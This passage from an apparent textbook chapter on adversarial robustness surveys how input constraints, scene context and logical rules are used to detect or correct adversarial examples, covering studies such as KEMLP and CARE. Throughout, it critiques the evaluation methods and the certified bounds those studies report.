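Rules about class labels compare a neural network's outputs with one another, so an attacker who can steer the outputs can also make them agree. A rule about the input is harder to evade. In a record of network traffic, for example, the average packet size must equal the number of bytes divided by the number of packets. A program can check this without using the neural network, so fooling the neural network does not hide a violation.

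### Combinations that cannot occur

Such rules are common in tabular data, where each input is a record with named fields. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial risk, lists four kinds. Some fields cannot change, such as a loan applicant's date of birth. Values must be valid, some fields depend on others, and fields must be consistent with one another.

Attacks designed for images do not enforce rules about input features. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes an attack that wrote values of up to 247,739 into a field called "State", which should contain one of a fixed set of categories. A constrained version of the attack produced valid records and took little extra time.

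A physically binding constraint limits every attacker. For example, UDP and TCP are the internet's two main transport protocols, and UDP traffic cannot carry TCP's control flags because UDP has no place for them. A regularity, by contrast, only describes what usually happens. If most connections to a server take place during office hours, an attacker can wait until morning, while an honest employee who works late will break the rule.

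Whether the defender needs to check a constraint also depends on how the attacker delivers the input. An attacker who sends real network traffic cannot produce an impossible record, because the monitoring software computes the fields from the packets. No check is needed in that case, and the constraint is mainly useful for correcting estimates of how vulnerable the model is. An attacker who fills in the record directly, as on an application form, can enter an impossible combination of values, so the defender has to check for it.

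### Learning the rules from clean records

Writing every constraint by hand is laborious, so Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues learned them from data in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021). They used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that at least one record violates.

Suppose the data contain two protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services: SSH (remote login), DNS (looking up addresses) and NTP (setting clocks). SSH appears only over TCP, DNS over both protocols and NTP only over UDP. The candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS" is false for the record of NTP over UDP, so the algorithm deletes it. Two of the rules it keeps are "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". Together they forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two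 combinations missing from the data. For continuous values such as packet rates, a clustering algorithm first groups the values into ranges.

The learned rules depend on how many values each part of a rule may list. If each part may list all values but one, the algorithm memorises the data and its rules accept only records already in that data. Sheatsley and colleagues allowed just one value, which forbids the fewest combinations and gives the attacker the most freedom. This limit would exclude every rule in the protocol example, but they still learned 5,330 rules from network traffic with 11 features and 1,995 from web pages with 10 features. About half of the web pages were phishing pages.

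A surviving rule may be a constraint that inputs must obey or only a pattern in the data, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. One rule it learned from the traffic data was that a rejected connection transfers zero bytes, which follows from how TCP works and how the dataset counts bytes. Another rule linked connection errors on a certain service to traffic spread over many destinations. That pattern reflects how attackers in the dataset searched for open services, and another attacker could search differently.

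Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone, and at least one rule was broken by 1.7% of the unaltered test records in the traffic data and 0.45% in the phishing data. A filter that rejected every record that broke a rule would therefore raise few false alarms, at least until ordinary traffic changed.

### How much accuracy the constraints recovered

Sheatsley and colleagues used PGD to attack a classifier for each dataset. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of the adversarial examples broke the learned rules. A system could reject all the examples that broke the rules.

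An attacker could also try to repair records that break the rules. The researchers simulated this step, which they call projection, with an algorithm that searches for values satisfying all the rules. It could change up to 20% of the features, which meant two in each of these datasets, and it chose the features whose values satisfied the fewest rules. If the repair failed, the researchers counted the record as correctly classified, because no such input could exist or a filter would reject it.

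Enforcing the constraints this way restored 34% of the model's accuracy on the phishing data. The gain came partly from repaired records that no longer fooled the classifier and partly from records that the search could not repair. The records it could not repair made up about 40% of the PGD examples for phishing.

These gains depend heavily on the attack. PGD changes almost every feature at once, so it is likely to break some rule. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the search could repair nearly all of them. The 82% therefore reflects PGD more than the data. A search allowed to change three or four features might also have repaired more of the PGD examples.

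There is some evidence that the constraints themselves hinder attackers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers enforced the rules at every step of the attack. The valid records sometimes formed small, separate regions, and the attack could not move between them.

The method suits data with few features, because the time needed to learn the rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Learning took three minutes for the traffic data, but only after the researchers cut the features from 41 to 11. This cut lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 77% to 70%.

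### Attacks that stay within the constraints

An attacker can also build the constraints into the search. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes a version of PGD that moves each feature in the direction

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_i \nabla_x\, \mathrm{penalty}_i(x)\Big),$$

where each penalty measures how badly the record breaks one constraint. Melacci and colleagues' knowledge-aware attack uses the same idea, but its penalties apply to the predicted labels.

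*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) combines CAPGD, an improved version of this search, with a slower search that needs no gradients. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of five network designs for tabular data against CAPGD with 100 steps. The URL dataset contains web addresses for detecting phishing, and LCLD contains loan records.

| Network | URL | LCLD |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.3 | 6.9 |
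| RLN | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 46.3 | 1.1 |
| STG | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 10.5 | 0.1 |

Under attack, four of the five networks were almost useless on the loan data, even though an attack only succeeded if it produced a valid record. Constraints shrink the space an attacker can search, but many adversarial examples may remain. The networks also differed under the same constraints, which suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the constraints.

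Benchmarks now test defences under these conditions. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used the combined attack to evaluate more than 200 models, covering seven defences adapted from work on images and five tasks from finance, healthcare and security. According to *FraudBench*, this benchmark leaves out features of real fraud detection, such as the rarity of fraud and the wide use of models built from decision trees. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on tabular data, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies constrained attacks to large pre-trained models for such data.

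Two 2026 papers on network intrusion try to describe what an attacker can really change. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) divides the features into those the attacker may alter, those the attack must recalculate as a result, and those that stay fixed. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets the attacker alter 42 features and translates the perturbation budget into ordinary units. A budget of 0.05 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.18, so a flow of 1,000 bytes could grow to about 1,180. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double the feature, which is plausible for someone who controls their own sending rate and packet sizes. A budget of 0.5 would allow a factor of about five, and the paper uses it only as a stress test.

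Other recent studies still use unconstrained attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that its five attacks can produce records that no real traffic could generate. It considers this a smaller problem for phishing, where attackers control most features of their own web addresses. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) interpret their results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that an attacker could send such traffic.

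Evidence on defences is mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records. It attacked them with *CaFA* (2025), which respects constraints learned from a database. The kernel machines were more robust than an ordinary neural network on phishing and bank-marketing data, but clearly less robust on the Adult dataset.

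These accuracies cover only the records that the attack left valid, so they aren't comparable with those of Sheatsley and colleagues. Suppose an attack alters 100 records, 60 of them become invalid, and the model classifies 10 of the other 40 correctly. Counting invalid records as successes for the defence gives an accuracy of 70%, while leaving them out gives 25%. The lower figure is more relevant when an attacker can discard invalid records instead of sending them.

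### Objects that do not fit the scene

Photographs have few strict constraints but many regularities. For example, stop signs are usually at junctions, near zebra crossings and street name signs. If a detector finds a speed-limit sign in such a place, the detection may be wrong.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, turned this observation into a detector called SCEME. It works with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first marks regions likely to contain objects and then labels each one:

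1. SCEME lets every region exchange information with the other regions and with the scene as a whole. Numerical gates control how much each region's description changes in response.
2. It combines the region's original features with the values of these gates. This is the region's context profile.
3. For each class, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) has learned the profiles of clean examples. SCEME passes the profile to the autoencoder for the predicted class.
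4. If the reconstruction differs from the profile by more than a threshold, SCEME flags the region as attacked.

When the detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the sign's profile goes to the speed-limit autoencoder, which reconstructs it badly because few of its training profiles were affected by a zebra crossing.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks, which gave an object the wrong label, hid it, or made the object detector report an object that wasn't there. The table shows the results on Pascal-VOC as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Feature squeezing, the image-simplifying detector mentioned earlier, does not explicitly use context.

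| Detector | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.597 |
| SCEME, region features only | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.828 |
| SCEME, full context profile | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 |

Most of the improvement over feature squeezing came from the region's own features. Those features already reflect some of the region's surroundings, because deep layers respond to large parts of the image. The comparison may therefore understate the value of context.

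The relationships between regions helped most when false alarms had to be rare. On 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN got wrong, SCEME caught 54% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% without the gate values. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the figures were 93% and 91%. These false-positive rates are per region. If each image had 100 regions and errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false alarm in almost 10% of clean images.

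SCEME depends on the inner workings of one detector. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, built SCENE-BERT, which needs only the detector's output. It writes each scene as a sentence whose words are objects and their rough positions, such as "bus, top left". A language model trained on clean scenes then estimates how well each word, when hidden, fits the others. SCENE-BERT uses the lowest score to decide whether to reject the image.

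With Faster R-CNN on Pascal-VOC, SCENE-BERT had an AUC of 0.88 for wrong labels and 0.74 for hidden objects. On MS COCO, where images contain 7.7 objects on average, the AUC for hidden objects was only 0.55, because a street with one car missing still looks normal. SCENE-BERT also misses plausible substitutions, such as a bus labelled as a car, for the same reason that a class hierarchy cannot catch a beaver labelled as a dolphin. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm, which is probably true of mistaking a bus for a car but would not be true of mistaking one speed limit for another.

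### Changing the object and its context together

Neither detector faced an attacker who took the context into account. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, later introduced such an attack on SCEME. The attack first perturbs the image until the object detector gives the chosen wrong label. It then adjusts the context profiles, without changing the image, so that the autoencoders reconstruct them well. Finally, it perturbs the image again to produce both the adjusted profiles and the wrong label. The L-infinity budget is 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

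The table gives the percentage of attacks that both fooled Faster R-CNN and got past SCEME, calculated by multiplying the two reported success rates. The threshold was set to flag 10% of clean images.

| Collection | Goal | Ignores context | Adapts to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | Wrong label | 19.3 | 80.2 |
| Pascal-VOC | Hidden object | 29.7 | 86.0 |
| Pascal-VOC | Invented object | 39.5 | 65.7 |
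| MS COCO | Wrong label | 11.1 | 72.7 |
| MS COCO | Hidden object | 10.9 | 68.6 |
| MS COCO | Invented object | 15.1 | 57.1 |

In one image, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, which is more likely to appear with a television. In another, it made the detector label a car as a bicycle and detect a nonexistent person on top of it. Mahmood and Elhamifar's label-consistent attack similarly keeps its false labels consistent with a class hierarchy.

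Attackers didn't need the defender's weights to cause wrong labels or invented objects. Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of the whole system on different images, and attacks developed on the copy worked about as well on the original. Limiting the perturbation to the target object, as an attacker using stickers might have to, reduced the combined success rate for wrong labels on Pascal-VOC from 80% to 59%. Attacks also succeeded less often in scenes with more objects, probably because more objects had to be consistent with one another.

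Context can help an attacker who has no access to the target. Cai, Xie and colleagues planned attacks using which objects usually appear together and their usual positions and sizes, which improved transfer to unseen detectors by up to 20 percentage points (*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, 2021). In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), attacks designed to produce a consistent scene succeeded 88.2% of the time on the model used to compute them, compared with 34.4% for attacks designed without context. On three other detectors, the context-consistent attacks succeeded 41% to 50% of the time, compared with 26% to 29% for the others.

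### Agreement between overlapping patches

Another consistency check compares a network's predictions for the same pixels in different surroundings. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "car", to every pixel, using the pixels around it. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, cut two overlapping patches from an image at random, segmented each separately and compared the labels where they overlapped. The labels mostly matched on clean street scenes but often differed on attacked images, because the perturbation depended on surroundings outside the patches.

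With five or more pairs of patches, the AUC was close to 100%, even under an adaptive attack that tried to produce the wrong labels both in the whole image and in randomly chosen patches. A comparison method that checked whether blurring changed the segmentation did much worse. Its AUC fell to 0% in some adaptive tests, meaning that the attacked images always looked more consistent than the clean ones.

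Xiao and colleagues attribute the defence's success to the random choice of patches, which the attacker cannot predict. Researchers made similar claims for random defences of classifiers until attackers averaged their gradients over enough random draws. Xiao and colleagues also designed the adaptive attack themselves, and its targets were extreme. One was to replace the segmentation of a whole street with a picture of Hello Kitty, which requires control over almost every pixel. An attack that only removed one pedestrian would leave most of the overlapping areas unchanged and might be much harder to detect.

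## Using rules to correct a prediction

A system that finds a contradiction among its outputs can try to correct the prediction instead of rejecting the input. For example, if a classifier labels a sign as a speed limit but a separate detector finds an octagonal border, the system can weigh the two and report a stop sign. The user still gets an answer, and robust accuracy is easier to interpret than with rejection because only a correct label counts as a success. However, correction is harder than rejection because the system has to work out which outputs are wrong, not just detect that they disagree.

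### Sufficient and necessary evidence

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system of this kind for 12 types of road sign. A main classifier labels the whole sign. Another 18 networks detect particular borders and contents, such as an octagon, an arrow or the digits "50". Before these detectors run, conventional image-processing software separates the sign from its background and isolates either the border or the outlines of the content.

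An octagonal border is sufficient evidence for a stop sign, because none of the other 11 signs is octagonal. It is also necessary, because a sign without one cannot be a stop sign. A round border is necessary for a 50 limit but not sufficient, because several other signs are round. The digits are the sufficient evidence for that sign.

An octagonal shape is both sufficient and necessary for a sign to be a stop sign, and KEMLP uses a separate detector for each condition. The strict detector supplies sufficient evidence, so its training heavily penalises false alarms. The lenient detector supplies necessary evidence, so its training penalises missed octagons.

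KEMLP combines the outputs in a factor graph, a network of variables joined by factors that score combinations of their values. Let $o$ be the final answer, with 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else. Let $s_*$ be the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ the outputs of the strict detectors and $s_j$ those of the lenient ones. Then

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big),$$

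where each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the $w$ are weights and $b_o$ is a constant for each answer.

If a strict detector is silent, its rule holds whatever the final answer is, so the detector has no effect. If it fires, only $o = 1$ satisfies the rule, and $w_i$ counts in favour of a stop sign. A lenient detector works the other way round. It has no effect when it fires, and when it is silent, $w_j$ counts against a stop sign. The logarithm of the odds of a stop sign is therefore

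$$b + w_*(2s_* - 1) + \sum_i w_i s_i - \sum_j w_j (1 - s_j),$$

with $b = b_1 - b_0$.

The table shows the results of this formula with invented weights of 1.5 for the main classifier, 2.2 for the strict octagon detector and 1.8 for the lenient one, and with $b = 0$.

| Situation | Main classifier | Strict detector | Lenient detector | Log-odds | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | Stop | Fires | Fires | 1.5 + 2.2 = 3.7 | 98% |
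| Stop sign, main classifier fooled | Other | Fires | Fires | −1.5 + 2.2 = 0.7 | 67% |
| Stop sign, strict detector fooled too | Other | Silent | Fires | −1.5 | 18% |
| Speed limit, main classifier fooled | Stop | Silent | Silent | 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 | 43% |
| Speed limit, lenient detector fooled too | Stop | Silent | Fires | 1.5 | 82% |

The system corrects the label when the attack fools only the main classifier, but it outputs the wrong label if the attack also fools one well-chosen detector.

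KEMLP learns its weights from examples. The main classifier is almost perfect on clean images, so training on those alone would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore simulated attacks by randomly flipping its answer in a share of the training examples. They did not change the detectors' outputs, so the learned weights suit attacks that affect only the main classifier.

### What independence contributes

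A mathematical analysis in the same paper shows how many weak detectors can outvote a fooled classifier. Suppose there are $n$ detectors of each kind, all equally good. Each strict detector fires on a share α of stop signs and a share $e$ of other signs. Each lenient detector is silent on a share α of other signs and a share $e$ of stop signs. Half the inputs are attacked, and the main classifier is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. Its answer is then no better than a coin toss, so it gets a weight of zero and the detectors decide by majority. Gürel and colleagues give the following lower limit for the accuracy:

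$$1 - \exp\big(-2n(\alpha - e)^2\big).$$

With $n = 5$, α = 0.8 and $e = 0.3$, the exponent is −2 × 5 × 0.25 = −2.5, and the accuracy is at least 0.918.

The formula needs a correction because five detectors of each kind cast ten votes, but the proof applies its inequality as if there were five. With the right count, the inequality guarantees an accuracy of only $1 - \exp(-n(\alpha - e)^2)$, or 0.71 in this case. The exact accuracy is 0.923 if ties count as errors, so the published formula's figure of 0.918 is still a valid lower bound here. In other cases the formula overstates the accuracy. With 100 detectors of each kind, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $e = 0.4$, it puts the error rate at no more than 0.03%, but the true rate is above 0.1%. The corrected formula still shows that accuracy approaches 100% as detectors are added.

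That conclusion assumes that the detectors are as reliable on attacked images as on clean ones, and that their errors are independent given the true class. For example, if one detector misses the octagon on a stop sign, the others must be no more likely to miss it.

Suppose instead that the five strict detectors always err together, and so do the five lenient ones. On a stop sign, the strict group fires with probability 0.8 and the lenient group with probability 0.7. The majority favours a stop sign only if both groups fire, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time instead of 92.3%. Adding more detectors of the same kind leaves the figure at 56%.

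An attacker has a strong incentive to make the detectors' errors coincide. All the detectors process the same image, so one perturbation can lower the scores of several at once if their gradients partly agree. A perturbation chosen to fool as many detectors as possible would not produce independent errors, although random dirt on a sign might.

Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees the pipeline will outperform the main classifier. At the rates above, the condition requires 14 detectors of each kind. The road-sign system had only one rule of each kind per sign, so the theorem does not explain its measured gains.

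### Results on road signs

For the physical attack, Gürel and colleagues took 40 pictures of American stop signs and digitally added Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. The main classifier recognised two of the altered signs (5%), while KEMLP recognised 35 (87.5%). Both recognised every unaltered sign. KEMLP's score rose to 100% with a main classifier trained to withstand small adversarial rectangles, although that classifier already scored 90% on its own.

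The next table gives accuracy in percent on 3,888 images of German signs. One main classifier had ordinary training and the other adversarial training, with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The fog and JPEG attacks optimise artificial fog and compression artefacts to mislead the classifier, while reduced contrast involves no attacker.

| Images | Ordinary classifier | KEMLP with it | Adversarially trained classifier | KEMLP with it |
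|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.38 | 98.28 | 93.72 | 96.79 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 84.21 | 92.08 |
| L-infinity, ε = 8 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 71.76 | 81.58 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 43.16 | 59.18 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 13.01 | 30.61 |
| Fog attack, weaker setting | 59.65 | 76.95 | 50.03 | 76.59 |
| JPEG attack, stronger setting | 27.01 | 63.40 | 26.16 | 68.70 |
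| Reduced contrast | 57.61 | 72.43 | 31.97 | 66.69 |

KEMLP improved accuracy on every kind of altered image here, including kinds for which adversarial training did not help or reduced accuracy. At ε = 8, adding rules to the ordinary classifier gave exactly the same accuracy as adversarial training, with a much smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

But those two figures of 71.76% measure accuracy under different attacks. Although the paper calls the attacks in this table "white-box", the attacker computed the perturbation on the main classifier alone. That attack targets the whole defence of the adversarially trained network but ignores KEMLP's detectors and rules, so KEMLP's figures are only loose upper limits on its robust accuracy.

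Even this attack seems to have damaged the detectors by accident. Between ε = 16 and ε = 32, the ordinary classifier lost about 10 points and KEMLP lost 23. If the detectors had been unaffected, KEMLP would probably have lost no more than the classifier whose errors it corrects.

Gürel and colleagues targeted the main classifier because the image-processing step has no usable gradient. They also trained a single substitute network to imitate the whole pipeline and transferred attacks from it. KEMLP scored 76.18% under this attack at ε = 8, compared with 60.52% for the main classifier. They conclude that KEMLP's robustness does not come only from gradient masking. Withstanding a transfer attack is weak evidence for that, since earlier defences have done so and then failed against an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could hold the sign's outline fixed, assuming a small perturbation barely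 moves it, and compute gradients through everything else, but the paper reports no such attack.

Tuning also improved the reported figures. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 settings for the share of flipped answers and reported the best results, which came from a share of 80% for the L-infinity attacks in the table and 40% for the stickers. A defender would not know which attack to expect, and so could not tune the share to it. With the share fixed at 50%, KEMLP still generally beat the main classifiers, so tuning does not account for all of the improvement.

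### Bounds that pass through the rules

A proof of robustness covers even attacks that nobody has thought to try. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) divide the proof into two steps. The first finds how far a perturbation can move the probability output by each network, which they call a sensor. The second finds how far those changes can move the final answer from the rule-based part, which they call the reasoning component.

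Randomised smoothing handles the first step. The earlier limit on how far an attack can lower a smoothed classifier's probability has a counterpart for raising it. With noise level σ and an L2 budget of $C$, a probability $p$ can rise to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + C/\sigma\big).$$

With $C = \sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.2 can rise to at most 0.563, and one of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.611.

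For the second step, the reasoning component is usually a Markov logic network, a factor graph built from weighted logical rules. It assigns a probability to every combination of true and false statements, and lowers that probability for each rule the combination breaks. For example, with two sensors, "cat" and "animal", and the rule that every cat is an animal, breaking the rule might multiply a combination's probability by 0.05.

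Suppose a picture of a motorbike scores 0.2 for each label. An attack can raise "cat" to 0.563, so the sensor alone has no certificate for its correct answer, "not a cat". The worst case for the pipeline is that both sensors rise to 0.563:

- "cat" and "animal" has a score of 0.563 × 0.563 = 0.317;
- "cat" without "animal" has a score of 0.563 × 0.437 × 0.05 = 0.012;
- the two combinations without "cat" have a total score of 0.437.

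The probability of "cat" is then 0.329 / (0.329 + 0.437), or 43%. This is below one half, so the rule certifies "not a cat" even though the attacker can perturb both sensors.

The same rule can remove a certificate. If a picture of a real cat scores 0.9 for each label, the "cat" sensor alone stays above 0.611 and has a certificate. When the rule is added and both sensors are at 0.611, the probability of "cat" is 49.7%. The rule can only provide evidence against "cat", so it makes the label harder to add and easier to remove. A system that uses only such rules would resist false alarms better than it resists attempts to hide something.

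### Why the general problem is hard

Two statements have four combinations, but 25 have more than 33 million. Exact reasoning in Markov logic networks is #P-complete in general, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions. No efficient method is known for these hardest problems.

Yang and colleagues prove that certifying the reasoning component is at least as hard as computing its answer. Suppose someone had a fast test for whether a small change in the component's parameters could move its output by more than a given amount. They could use it to compute the output itself:

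1. They add an artificial parameter β that multiplies the score of every combination in which the answer is "yes" by $e^\beta$. If the original total scores for "yes" and "no" are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$, the probability of "yes" becomes $e^\beta Z_1 / (Z_0 + e^\beta Z_1)$.
2. They run the test repeatedly to measure how much the output moves when β changes slightly.
3. They search for the β at which it moves most. This is where the probability is one half, so $e^\beta = Z_0 / Z_1$.
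4. That ratio gives the original probability, $Z_1 / (Z_0 + Z_1)$.

A fast certifier would therefore also solve the counting problem. This is a worst-case result, and sets of rules that are small or connected in simple ways can still be manageable. Yang and colleagues efficiently derive exact limits for some tree-shaped Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies as arrows between variables.

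For Markov logic networks, the limit on the final probability is looser, and computing it assumes that exact reasoning is feasible. The probability is a ratio of two sums, and the numerator and denominator are bounded separately. The sensor values that are worst for one may not be worst for the other, which causes the same kind of slack as bound propagation does inside a neural network. Adding adjustable terms that penalise the mismatch reduces this slack.

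### Partial attacks and certified accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested the method on PrimateNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of 18 kinds of primate. The method used 25 sensors, one for each kind and one for each of seven broader groups, such as "ape" and "lemur". The rules place each animal in its groups and exclude incompatible labels. The table shows the percentage of predictions that the method certified as correct at a noise level of 0.25.

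| L2 budget | Share of sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 84.98 | 53.14 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.26 | 52.35 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.22 | 20.24 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.17 | 20.00 |

The gains are large when few sensors are under attack and shrink as the share of attacked sensors rises. These figures are based on the assumption that at least half of the 25 sensors still receive the original image. An attacker who alters the photograph before any sensor processes it changes the input to all 25, so the figures do not certify the system against that attack. The assumption might fit a system with separate cameras.

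In a second experiment, the attacker targeted every sensor. The sensors were three language models that extracted share prices, percentage changes and the direction of movement from news articles, and the rules required their outputs to agree arithmetically. With the rules, the system certified 100% of its price predictions when the attacker could lower each sensor's confidence in its leading answer by 0.5, compared with 94.74% without them. At 0.9, the figures were 58.82% and 38.39%. The experiment perturbed the confidence values directly, so it does not show how much of an article an attacker would have to rewrite.

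### CARE

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids both the counting problem and the assumption about untouched sensors by applying randomised smoothing to the whole pipeline. Each noisy copy of the image goes through every sensor and then the reasoning component, and the most frequent final label becomes the prediction. The certificate depends only on how often the whole system returns that label, so it needs no assumption about independence.

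Certifying a prediction requires running the reasoning component thousands of times per image. CARE therefore replaces exact reasoning with a graph convolutional network, a neural network whose units exchange information along the links of a graph. Each class or attribute is a node, and links connect those that appear in the same rule. Training alternates between adjusting the network to match the probabilities implied by the rules, with help from the correct labels, and adjusting the weights of the rules. The computation needed for reasoning then grows linearly with the number of links instead of exponentially. The certificate remains valid even if the network approximates the logic badly, because it guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it follows the rules.

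Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four collections:

- AwA2 has photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The system has 163 outputs and 1,590 rules, such as "every raccoon is furry".
- Word50 has images of 50 five-letter words. The rules link each word to its letters.
- GTSRB is the set of 12 German road signs that Gürel and colleagues used.
- The fourth contains harmless and malicious PDF files. An L0 budget limits the number of yes-or-no features that the attacker may change.

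The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The multi-task network learns the extra attributes but has no rules.

| Collection | Budget | Best method without extra attributes | Multi-task network | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | L2 2.0 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 61.8 |
| Word50, whole words | L2 0.5 | 24.8 | 11.8 | 73.6 |
| GTSRB | L2 0.4 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| PDF malware | L0 7 | 22.6 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

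On the PDF files, almost all the gain came from learning the extra attributes, since the multi-task network did nearly as well without any rules. On AwA2 and Word50, the extra attributes did not help by themselves, and the gain came from CARE's structure, which includes separate sensors as well as rules. On AwA2, certified accuracy at the same budget rose from 29.2% with ten randomly chosen attribute sensors to 57.8% with 70, but the number of rules also rose, so the experiment does not show whether the sensors or the rules mattered more.

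AwA2 assigns attributes to each class rather than each photograph, so every raccoon is "furry" whether or not its fur is visible. In effect, each sensor learns a different way to divide the 50 animals into two groups. Several sensors can then be wrong without changing which animal best fits the whole set, much as redundant digits protect a message against errors. The individual images need no labels beyond the name of the animal.

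Word50 has the most favourable structure for correction. Any three letters identify the word, so any two words differ in at least three places, and misreading one letter still leaves the right word as the closest match. The letters also occupy different pixels, so an attacker who divides an L2 budget of 0.5 equally between two letters has only about 0.35 for each. Under the L-infinity norm this advantage disappears, because the attacker can change every letter by up to ε per pixel. The same applies to the border and contents of a road sign.

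CARE's gain was smallest on the road signs. It certified 1.1 points more than the best alternative at a budget of 0.4, and 0.3 points more (51.9% against 51.6%) at a budget of 1.2. KEMLP had gained 28.6 points on the same 12 signs at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which permits an L2 change of up to 1.74. The two results are not directly comparable, because CARE was compared with methods that were already robust, and KEMLP with an undefended network. But CARE's certificates cover attacks on every sensor, which KEMLP's test did not include, so CARE's smaller gain is a reason to doubt that KEMLP would keep its full advantage against an adaptive attacker.

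Zhang and colleagues also tested CARE against actual attacks. On AwA2, with an L2 budget of 3.0 and a noise level of 1.0, it classified 68.6% of the images correctly, compared with 31.6% for the best alternative. In the main tests, the perturbation was again computed on the main sensor alone, so the certified figures are better evidence.

### When the rules spread an error

Correction can also turn a right output into a wrong one, as Teso objected in 2019. In his example, two images show digits that must add up to 5, and the network can barely recognise the second. An attack on the first image then also affects the prediction for the second, because the sum is enforced as a hard constraint.

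The same thing can happen to a clear image if the attack produces a sufficiently confident error. Suppose the images show a 1 and a 4. The network gives the second image a 90% probability of being a 4 and 5% of being a 3. The attacker perturbs only the first image, so that it looks like a 2. The constraint leaves (1, 4) and (2, 3) as the possible answers:

| Network's confidence that the first digit is 2 | Score for (1, 4) | Score for (2, 3) | Answer |
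|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (1 has 10%) | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | (1, 4), both correct |
| 99% (1 has 1%) | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.050 | (2, 3), both wrong |

If the network assigns 90% confidence to the false digit, the rule corrects the attacked reading, but at 99% it changes the correct reading of the second, unaltered digit instead. Without the rule, the network would have read the second digit correctly in both cases. The rule keeps the reading with the more extreme odds, and attackers can often produce errors with extremely high confidence. A soft rule with a large enough weight has the same effect.

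Markov logic networks can revise any of their statements, so an attack on one sensor can alter several answers. KEMLP limits this damage because its rules change only the final label and leave the detectors' outputs as they were. A fooled detector can still overturn a correct prediction by the main classifier, and even on clean images the rules reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Correction also hides any contradiction between the original outputs, because the revised outputs agree. A developer who wants the option of rejecting the input should therefore compute the constraint loss before the rules change the outputs.

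A certificate for the whole pipeline would cover this kind of spreading within its perturbation budget, provided it applied to every output the user relies on. The work on reasoning shortcuts shows that an output labelled "octagon" may not actually respond to octagons, and the certificate would not rule this out.
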